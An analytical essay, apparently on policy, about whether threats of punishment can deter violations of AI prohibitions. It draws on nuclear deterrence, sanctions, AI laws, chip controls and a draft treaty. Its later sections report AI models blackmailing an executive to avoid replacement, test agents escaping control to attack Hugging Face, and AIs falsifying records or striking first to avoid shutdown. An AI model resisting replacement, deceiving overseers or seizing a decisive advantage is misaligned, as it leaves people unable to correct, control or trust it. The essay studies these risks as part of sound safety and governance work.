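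Answers from people still in office are less informative, because admitting they would not retaliate would weaken the deterrent. When an MP asked Theresa May in 2016 whether she was prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, she said yes. Any prime minister who wanted to keep the weapons could be expected to say the same, whatever she wrote in her letters of last resort.

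Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays an American president. Officers report that missiles appear to be on their way, and the participant has about 15 minutes to respond. In early trials most people chose to launch nuclear weapons. But they were acting on a warning, before any harm, and could hope to destroy some of the enemy's forces, so the simulation does not test whether they would have retaliated after the missiles had landed.

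Players in wargames have been more cautious. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of 26 games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. Most of their decisions were about whether to use the weapons first, so the games are only indirect evidence about retaliation. In the more recent wargame that Sagan describes, two groups of American officials disagreed about whether to retaliate with a nuclear weapon after the Russian side had used one.

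Anger may make retaliation more likely than backward induction implies. In an experiment, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let students in groups of four contribute money to a shared project and then pay to fine one another. The groups changed after every round, so students could not gain from any change in the behavior of those they fined. More than four in five nevertheless paid to punish someone at least once. The political scientists Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argue that this desire for revenge makes threats of nuclear retaliation believable.

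Paying a few coins to fine a fellow student is very different from killing millions of people, and a cabinet may behave differently from an angry individual. Still, an attacker that relied on the survivors staying calm would be taking a great risk. Most evidence on willingness to retaliate comes from people who had lost nothing, so we cannot tell from it how leaders would act after losing their capital and perhaps their families. Sanctions arouse weaker feelings, and the governments that impose them have more time to change their minds.

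### Violations that governments hid

Before governments can punish a violation together, someone has to make it known. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that American leaders sometimes kept quiet about another country's nuclear weapons programme when they thought that it was irreversible and that news of it would lead other countries to follow.

The model has three players: an enforcer, a possible violator and an onlooker. The enforcer discovers violations through its intelligence agencies, and the onlooker learns of them only if the enforcer reveals them. Once exposed, the violator can give up its programme or keep it and accept the punishment. The onlooker then decides whether to break the rule too. It may do so because the violator now threatens it, or because it concludes that fewer countries respect the rule than it had thought.

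The enforcer wants as many countries as possible to comply and pays a small cost for keeping a secret. Its best choice depends on how the other two would react:

| | News would lead others to violate | Others would comply anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Violator would give up | Reveal | Reveal |
| Violator would carry on | Hide | Reveal |

For example, suppose the enforcer gains 10 from each country that complies and loses 1 by keeping a violation secret. If the violator will not stop and the onlooker would copy it, revealing the violation leaves neither country complying, and the enforcer gets 0. Hiding it keeps the onlooker in compliance, and the enforcer gets 9. But if exposure would make the violator stop, revealing the violation leaves both countries complying, and the enforcer gets 20.

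Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with declassified American documents on 13 cases. They found that the United States hid the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It publicised the others.

By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to force Israel to destroy it. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and later seek weapons of their own. They also feared that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden might lose faith in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kissinger wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, and they reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce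 its weapons. In return, Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to give them up.

The United States treated South Korea very differently. In 1975 it discovered that the country was moving towards a nuclear weapon. South Korea depended on American troops, trade and loans, so officials expected pressure to work. They alerted possible suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. Officials did not expect Brazil to yield to pressure, but they publicised its programme too, because they thought Argentina was unlikely to respond by building weapons.

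A simpler explanation, that the United States protected its friends, may partly account for its silence about Pakistan, but India and Iraq were not American allies, and South Korea was. The documents are good evidence of what officials believed, but having only five hidden programmes makes it hard to separate the motives completely.

These findings undermine deterrence, because a government that expects the enforcer to expose and punish a half-finished programme but help conceal a finished one has reason to hurry. A secretly trained AI model could be a similar case. No one can verify that a government has deleted such a model, so an intelligence agency that discovered one might fear that publicising the discovery would only persuade other countries to train their own.

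Secrecy also damages trust in the rule. If countries know that the enforcer hides some violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may start to arm against programmes that do not exist. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation would be less free to keep such secrets. It would sometimes have to reveal violations that nobody could reverse.

### Punishment after nuclear tests and chemical attacks

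Governments have to decide how to respond to a public violation. Their responses to India and Pakistan, North Korea and Syria differed in severity and duration.

A 1994 American law required the president to punish any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that exploded a nuclear device. The president had to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and oppose loans to that country from international banks. India tested nuclear weapons anyway, on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton imposed the sanctions at once and urged Pakistan not to follow, but Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May.

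Congress began to weaken the sanctions within two months. In July it exempted food exports because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other penalties for a year. President Bush lifted what remained in September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan both said they would stop testing, but they kept their weapons.

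Like one of Schelling's burned bridges, the law left the president almost no choice, and it did make punishment prompt. But Congress could rewrite the law whenever it became inconvenient, and did. If governments fixed penalties for AI violations in advance, legislatures could rewrite them too.

North Korea's punishment lasted much longer. After its first nuclear test, in October 2006, the UN Security Council banned trade with it in major weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. North Korea returned to negotiations, and the United States released some of its frozen money and removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks then broke down, and North Korea tested again in 2009.

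By September 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. That year the Security Council banned its main exports, including coal, iron and seafood, and restricted its oil imports. Official trade collapsed, but North Korea kept its weapons and went on building missiles. Enforcement then weakened. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, ended the work of the UN experts who monitored violations.

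Roberts had already noticed how hard it was to hold such coalitions together. In the 1990s, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq, because neither group felt threatened. But he also reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited sanctions with helping bring about the 1994 agreement that froze its plutonium programme. North Korea had not yet tested a weapon, so it could still make concessions without giving up a proven arsenal.

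In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line and bring "enormous consequences". A year later Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus. The British parliament voted against joining a military response, and Obama asked Congress to approve one. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons.

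Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014, but it had not declared everything, and its forces were soon dropping chlorine. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Within three days, President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the airbase the attackers had used. A year later, after a chlorine attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired about 100 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

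Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after the strikes. The strikes may have been part of the reason, but the government also had less need of chemical weapons. Rebels surrendered Douma the day after the attack there, and the government soon controlled most of the areas where it had used such weapons.

| Case | Threat beforehand | Punishment | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
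| India and Pakistan, 1998 | Automatic American sanctions | Loss of aid, credit and arms sales | Weakened within months, lifted in 2001 | Both kept their weapons and announced an end to testing |
| North Korea, from 2006 | Diplomatic warnings and further sanctions | UN sanctions, severe from 2016 and 2017 | Still in force in 2025, but poorly enforced | Five more tests and a larger arsenal |
| Syria, 2013 | "Enormous consequences" | No strike, but loss of declared chemical weapons | Disarmament took about nine months | Further attacks with chlorine and sarin |
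| Syria, 2017 and 2018 | Warnings after earlier attacks | Missile strikes | One night each | Another major attack in 2018, then few reports |

The sanctions on India and Pakistan ended soonest because the United States came to want other things from both countries. The sanctions on North Korea lasted because it had less to offer, though it also had less trade to lose. In Syria, the threat of punishment achieved most in 2013, when the government still had chemical weapons it could surrender. Removing them could not undo the deaths in Ghouta, but it prevented some later attacks. Governments seem more willing to act when there is still something to recover.

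Blandford argues that breaking a security commitment has consequences beyond formal sanctions. It makes a country look dangerous, and others respond by forming alliances against it, building up their own forces and refusing to cooperate informally. They do this to protect themselves, so the response doesn't depend on a will to punish and doesn't fade when attention moves elsewhere. India had made no treaty commitment not to test nuclear weapons, but it faced a response of this kind within 17 days of its own tests, when Pakistan tested too. Such responses can also spread what the rule was meant to prevent.

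### The states that never began

All these governments had heard a threat and ignored it. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that such cases make sanctions look less effective than they are. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries that acquired the technology to make nuclear weapons. Countries that depended heavily on American trade and protection had the most to lose, and Miller finds that they have rarely started nuclear weapons programmes since. Those that did start were mostly countries with little to lose, such as North Korea, so sanctions unsurprisingly failed to stop them.

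Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons. The threat of sanctions stops 18 of them from starting a weapons program, and the other two build weapons and keep them despite being sanctioned. Anyone who studied only the sanctions that governments imposed would count two failures and no successes, although the threat had worked in 18 of 20 cases.

Miller's argument is hard to confirm in any particular case, because a government that never started a nuclear weapons program leaves few records of why. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they have less need for nuclear weapons. Others may never have wanted them, or may have thought them wrong. Miller's comparison of countries before and after the laws makes it more plausible that sanctions played a part, but it cannot fully rule out these other explanations.

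If Miller is right, punishing a violator that will never give in can still be worthwhile, because it shows other governments that the threat was serious. Lifting the sanctions early has the opposite effect, even when they have failed to change the violator's mind. The United States gained Pakistan's help in 2001 and a closer partnership with India afterwards, but any government considering a nuclear test could see that the American sanctions had lasted about three years.

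## What companies, governments and AI systems could lose

The threat of sanctions may deter a country that depends on American trade but fail against one like North Korea, which has less to lose. A company, a government or eventually an AI system could violate an AI prohibition, and a punisher would have to threaten each with a different loss.

### Fines for developers

Most penalties that AI developers now face are fines. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules. The maximum is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as of July 2026.

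The Act sets a higher maximum fine, 7 percent of turnover or 35 million euros, for the practices it prohibits outright, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. These practices are uses of AI, such as social scoring, and do not include training a dangerous model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market among those the Act covers. A company that trained a model in secret and kept it for itself might fall outside the Act altogether.

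California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

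| Law | Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Prohibited use of AI | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Failure to publish, report or follow the company's own framework; false statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, enforceable from January 2027 | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

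The American fines are tiny compared with the value of a leading developer. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A $1 million fine would be about the same share of that value as ten cents is of $175,000.

The European fines rise with a company's sales. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales could face a fine of $1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Even if punishment were certain, a developer that made $2 billion in profit from the violation would still keep $500 million. With an even chance of punishment, the fine would deter only violations worth less than $750 million.

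Earlier versions of the American laws set higher maximum fines. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York's maximum fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30 percent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

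Fines under the current laws mostly punish missing documents and late reports, and a company that caused a disaster would also face lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges. The duties in New York's law add to those under other laws. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a developer that failed to report such a disaster would risk a fine of only $1 million for a first violation.

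A 2025 New York law raised the ordinary maximum fine for a corporate felony to only $80,000, but courts can instead impose up to three times what the company gained from the offence, according to the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law* (2025). A fine of three times the gain deters companies of any size whenever the chance of punishment is above one in three. Applying this rule to AI would be difficult, because a court would have to put a price on what a developer had learned from a prohibited model.

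### How limited liability caps the threat

Even if lawmakers removed the caps on fines, a company's owners would not pay for all the harm it could do. Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. This can make a reckless decision profitable for them.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion is deciding whether to release a risky model. The release has a 90 percent chance of adding $10 billion to the company's value, and a 10 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage and bankrupting the company. The expected damage is $50 billion. But the shareholders' expected gain is $9 billion and their expected loss is only $2 billion, so the release is in their interest. If they had to pay for all the damage, they would oppose the release.

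Limited liability weakens the threat of punishment most when the developer is small or failing. A developer worth over a trillion dollars could lose a great deal, and for now the laws' maximum fines limit its losses far more than the possibility of bankruptcy does.

### Losing the right to do business

The American accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The fine was only $500,000, but the firm also had to stop auditing public companies, which was its main business. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

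AI developers depend on markets in a similar way. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer with $50 billion in annual sales earned a quarter of them in Europe, leaving that market would lose it $12.5 billion in sales every year, while a single fine would be at most $1.5 billion. But if the developer ignored the request, the Commission could fine it again, by up to 3 percent of turnover, so the threat of losing the market depends on whether European governments would block the model.

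New York's amended RAISE Act comes close to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, so the state would need further powers to bar a developer for being unsafe.

Losing computing power could be worse for a developer than losing one market. Many developers rent chips from a few large cloud companies, and a government could order those companies to stop serving a violator. A leading developer that lost access to its chips for six months could train no new models and serve few customers while its rivals carried on. Unlike a fine, the cutoff would also make another violation harder during those months.

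The Andersen case also illustrates why governments hesitate to use such penalties. Closing a company punishes innocent employees and customers, and it cannot be undone if the verdict was wrong. Many lawyers believe Andersen's collapse made prosecutors more reluctant to charge large firms. A government that relied on a developer's models to run its services would have another reason to be lenient, and the developer would know this.

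### California's suit against OpenAI

The first major attempt to punish a developer for losing control of its AI agents began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group as defendants. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI also misled the public about its safeguards and resisted the state's investigation.

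Bonta is relying on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and the other against public nuisances. The suit seeks court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

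The size of the penalty therefore depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one per defendant for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of violations. They made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

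Taking away OpenAI's profits may achieve little, because the agents were taking an internal test that earned no money directly. The company may have saved time by cutting corners, but a court would struggle to measure how much. Orders to slow down or isolate future tests could hurt the company more and would also reduce the danger.

OpenAI objects that California's suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A spokesperson said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Using those reports to punish OpenAI could discourage other developers from publishing their own, although Bonta also accuses the company of withholding information.

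California has leverage over OpenAI beyond this suit. KQED notes that OpenAI reached an agreement with Bonta when it restructured as a for-profit company. OpenAI may need the state's approval again, so it has reason to stay on good terms with California. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, so the company faces the combined cost of many cases.

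### Punishing individuals

Executives may fear prison more than a fine on their company, which shareholders mostly pay. A company can cover many of its executives' legal costs, but nobody else can serve their prison sentences. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but it is a civil case and cannot send anyone to prison.

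The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for an irreversible act. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. No one could reverse the changes, and the girls may pass them on to their own children. A third child with edited genes was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the three had forged ethics documents and had acted for fame and profit.

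The threat of prison had never been clear, so the case does not show that it fails to deter such acts. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos but set no prison term. China has since made it a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. No one is known to have repeated the experiment in the five years after the verdict. Fear of prison may have contributed, but so may near-universal condemnation by other scientists and doubts about the technique's safety.

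He Jiankui was easy to identify because the fame he wanted depended on telling the world what he had done. But an executive who approved secret AI training could profit without telling anyone. Prosecutors would also have to work out who was responsible in a company where hundreds of people had each made a small part of the decision.

He Jiankui's punishment took away only part of what he valued. His university dismissed him, but after his release in 2022 he returned to gene-editing research and later proposed new work on embryos. He would have lost more if the penalty had ended his career, and an AI researcher might fear a lifelong ban from the field more than a short prison sentence. A government could not impose either penalty on someone who had moved to a country that welcomed their work. It would also be unlikely to prosecute executives who had broken an international agreement on its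 orders.

### Chips as leverage over governments

When a government is the violator, punishment has to come from other governments. Cutting off its supply of advanced AI chips is an obvious threat, because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that can print their finest features at scale.

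The United States has been tightening its control over this supply. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, so they did not have to import them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, one of these developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

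A year's delay would be a heavy penalty in such a competitive industry. But the rule restricts Chinese companies whether or not they or their government have broken any agreement, so it works by denial rather than punishment. If China has already lost access to foreign chips, it can't lose that access by violating an AI agreement, and the United States could gain leverage only by offering to restore it.

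Loss of rented computing power would be a particularly suitable punishment to threaten, because a data centre can cut off a customer the same day. A government that has bought chips can keep using them for years after its supplier stops selling. A future agreement might therefore let a country rent large amounts of foreign computing power for permitted uses as long as it respected the prohibitions, though the country might refuse to depend on a rival in this way.

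### When the target can replace what it loses

The threat to withhold chips weakens as the target learns to make its own. Suppose a government would lose 20 a year without foreign chips, and a violation is worth 50 to it. If it needs five years to build a replacement industry, the supplier can threaten a loss of 100, enough to deter the violation. If the government has also stockpiled two years' worth of chips, the loss falls to 60, which is only just enough. If it can replace the chips within a year, the loss is at most 20, and the violation is worthwhile.

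Carrying out the threat, or even making it too often, encourages the target to prepare. In 2010, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing captain, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. These metals are essential for strong magnets and many electronic devices. Japan responded by investing in an Australian mining company, recycling more and finding substitutes. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade.

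Replacement can also be slow. Japan was still buying most of its rare earths from China ten years later. China may find chips harder to replace than Japan found rare earths. Huawei already designs AI chips, but Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Foreign companies also keep improving their chips, so a country that could make last year's chips would still lose something if it were cut off from newer ones.

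A country that can't replace the best chips may still be able to commit some violations, however, because better training methods let it do more with inferior ones. Losing supplies also does little to a model that already exists. The loss mainly limits how many copies the violator can run and how soon it can train a successor.

Suppliers can suffer too. In 2025 China restricted its exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers depend on. In a truce that autumn, China suspended its newest restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Either government would have to expect similar retaliation if it cut the other off for violating an AI agreement.

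### Trade, allies and military force

Sanctions on trade and finance affect more of a country's economy than controls on chips, but large countries can adapt to them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut off much of the country's trade. Russia sold more oil to China and India, and its economy shrank only slightly that year before growing again in 2023. China's economy is many times larger than Russia's, and similar sanctions on China would do much more damage to the countries imposing them.

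The threat of losing an ally's support can be stronger, as it was for South Korea in the 1970s. Many countries that might host a secret AI project also depend on American protection, and some buy American chips too. The threat would not work against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because neither relies on a protector.

Threats of military punishment are also more believable against some countries than others. A powerful country could threaten to bomb a weaker one's power stations if it discovered a prohibited model in that country. The same threat between nuclear-armed rivals would be hard to believe, since carrying it out could start a nuclear war over a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Rivals might believe a threat of smaller steps, such as moving forces closer or arming the violator's neighbours.

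### Enforcement in the proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would combine several of these threats. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

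These rules would make the loss of hardware a serious penalty. A violator left with only 16 chips would need roughly two to five years to reach the prohibited threshold, depending on how efficiently it used them. Inspectors would know where most chips were before any violation, so the coalition would know what to demand. A government that controlled the buildings holding the chips could still refuse to hand them over.

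The proposal offers reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and economic sanctions are a further option. The coalition could later withdraw these benefits from a member that broke the rules, and members that had come to rely on them would have more to lose. The draft also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, but their purpose would be to stop a dangerous AI project before it succeeded.

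The two leading members would be the hardest to punish. Under the proposal, they would persuade or pressure almost everyone else, which is plausible given their combined control over chips, trade and security. If one cheated, only the other would have comparable power, and the two would have to stop acting together before one could punish the other. If the other resumed its own AI development in response, that would only restore the balance and add to the danger.

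### Threatening an AI system

An AI system cannot go to prison, and no country's law lets it own property that a court could take. When AI agents do damage today, the law punishes the people or companies that ran them. Developers can penalise an act during training so that the system learns to avoid it, but this differs from deterrence because it changes the system's behaviour directly. Deterrence requires a system that pursues goals, understands the threat and expects to achieve less by ignoring it.

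*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines when a threat would work on an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare. In its example, the system's goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the system. Possible sanctions include fines, limits on electricity or computing power, loss of internet access, and loss of a bond the system had deposited to guarantee good behaviour.

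The system prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. With invented numbers, the outcomes might look like this:

| Outcome | Value to the AI system | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the zinc | 6 | 6 |
| It steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| It steals and people punish it | −5 | −3 |

If the system stole the zinc, people would lose 8 by doing nothing and 3 by punishing it, so they would punish it. The system foresees this and buys the zinc instead. Trade gets it what it wants with the smallest loss, so it does not need to share human values or respect property.

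The result reverses if punishing the system harms people more than the theft does. If they would lose 12 by punishing it but only 8 from the theft, they would not punish it, and the system would steal. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive. People who depend on an AI system might be in this position. Limiting its computing power could interrupt hospitals, banks and power grids, and punishing a more useful system would do more harm to everyone else.

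In the model, people punish the system partly because they get the zinc back. If the theft were irreversible, they would lose another 3 by punishing, on top of the 8 already lost, and would be better off doing nothing. Like the survivors of a nuclear attack, they would need another reason to punish, such as preventing the system's next theft or warning other systems.

A bond reduces both problems because the punisher already holds what it would confiscate. Suppose the system deposits 20 with a bank before it starts work and forfeits the money if it steals. Keeping the money costs people almost nothing, even when they cannot recover the zinc. But the system must first own something it can deposit, and it must trust people to return the money if it does not steal.

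Thompson also assumes that people always notice the theft. If they noticed and punished it with probability *p*, the system's expected payoff would be 10 − 15*p* from stealing and 6 from buying, so it would buy only if *p* were above about 27 percent. An AI system good at falsifying records could push the probability below that. The model also fails against a system strong enough to evade or undo any sanction. Thompson accepts that sanctions would then be pointless and looks for other restraints.

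Thompson argues that an AI system with any goal will look for the most efficient way to reach it, and so will respond to incentives. This is plausible for a system that plans consistently, but current systems are less predictable. A threat to limit electricity could have influenced the agents that attacked Hugging Face only if they had connected it with their test score.

Threats can also provoke an AI system. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, AI models acting as a company's email agent learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Several leading models usually responded with blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of trials. The scenario was artificial and left the models few other options, and newer models may behave differently. The models also faced replacement whatever they did, so they had nothing to gain by behaving well. A threat of shutdown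 might work better if the system could keep running as long as it complied.

Punishment may also fail to deter a model that runs as many copies. If one of a thousand running copies misbehaves, the operator can delete it, but that copy may not care about its own survival as long as the others keep pursuing the same goal. To deter it, the operator might have to threaten something that all the copies want, and carrying out the threat would punish 999 copies that had done nothing wrong. A copy that had already escaped might not care what happened to the rest.

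### Rights that a system could lose

Legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems more to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that capable systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The proposal is meant to keep humans safe, so it does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

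They start with a conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Humans have reason to switch off or retrain such a system because it may become dangerous. The system expects this, so it has reason to disable humans first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

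They argue that a promise not to harm AI systems needlessly would do little to change this, because humans would still have good reasons to break the promise and the system would have no reason to believe it. Trade is different because both sides gain from continuing it. If a system could sell its work, keep the earnings and spend them on its own goals, an attack would put all its future income at risk. Many small exchanges would also let each side test the other before relying on it for anything important.

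Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to an AI system that discounts each future year by 5 percent, so all its future trade is worth 200. An attack is equally likely to gain it 300 or to get it shut down with nothing, so attacking is worth 150 on average. A system with rights would keep trading, because that is worth more than attacking. But one without rights that expected to be shut down anyway would attack, since even a poor chance of success is better than none.

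Courts could also seize the same property. A system that broke a contract or damaged someone else's computer could pay compensation from its own savings, and it would have a reason to avoid fines. The law could also use milder penalties for small offences and reserve shutdown for serious ones.

One objection is that the rights could make an attack easier. A system that can earn money can buy chips, hire people and pay for lobbying. In the example, if its wealth raised the chance of a successful attack from 50 to 80 percent, the attack would be worth 240, more than trade. A government could limit what AI systems may own or buy, but each limit would also reduce what they had to lose. If human work became less useful to AI systems, trade would be worth less to them and attack would become more attractive by comparison.

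Others may doubt that humans would respect the rights. A legislature could revoke rights it had granted, and it would be tempted to if AI systems became rich. Suppose the system in the example estimated a 10 percent chance each year that humans would permanently seize its property and end the trade. Its future trade would then be worth only about 69, and it would do better to attack. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, so a system would have some reason to doubt that the rights would last.

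The proposal would also be expensive for developers, who now keep everything their models earn. Safety researchers need to be able to inspect, retrain and shut down a model, and contracts that protected it from interference could prevent this. A government could leave out this protection and give AI systems only economic rights. But a system trying to achieve its present goals might place little value on money if its developer could retrain it the next day to pursue different ones.

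## When the gain from crossing exceeds any sanction

All these penalties need someone to impose them. A court has to collect the fine, and a supplier has to be able to refuse the next shipment of chips. Most breaches of an AI prohibition would leave courts and suppliers unharmed. But if a government used a prohibited system to paralyse its rivals' armed forces and economies, nobody could punish it afterwards. The condition for deterrence therefore has to allow for a punisher that may not survive the crossing:

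(1 − *d*) × *i* × *w* × *L* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that the crossing disables the punisher, *i* is the chance that investigators identify the violator, and *w* is the chance that a surviving punisher acts. As before, *L* is the loss and *G* is the gain.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crossing is worth 50 to the violator and that the greatest loss anyone could impose on it is 100. Investigators have a 90 percent chance of identifying the violator, and a surviving punisher has an 80 percent chance of acting. If nothing can disable the punisher, the expected penalty is 72, which is enough to deter the crossing. The penalty shrinks as *d* rises:

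| Chance of disabling the punisher | Expected penalty | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 69 |
| 20% | 58 | 87 |
| 31% | 50 | 101 |
| 50% | 36 | 139 |
| 90% | 7 | 694 |
| 100% | 0 | No loss is enough |

The violator has only 100 to lose, so no sanction can deter it once *d* passes about 31 percent. Even if successful investigation and punishment were certain, that threshold would rise only to 50 percent.

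A violator that disables its punishers can probably also take more from them. If those extra gains are worth another 100, the threat of punishment stops deterring once *d* passes about 13 percent. The violator acts on its own estimate of *d*, so an overconfident government may go ahead even when its rivals could strike back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) derives a similar condition for a nuclear first strike. Suppose the attack itself costs 10, and retaliation after a failed attack would cost the attacker 1,000. If the attacker has an even chance of destroying its enemy's arsenal, striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 1,020. That threshold falls to about 122 with a 90 percent chance and about 20 with a 99 percent chance. An attacker nearly certain of disarming its enemy would therefore be tempted to strike even with little to gain.

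### The case for a decisive advantage

Whether *d* could be high for AI depends on the disputed idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Some writers expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain such a lead.

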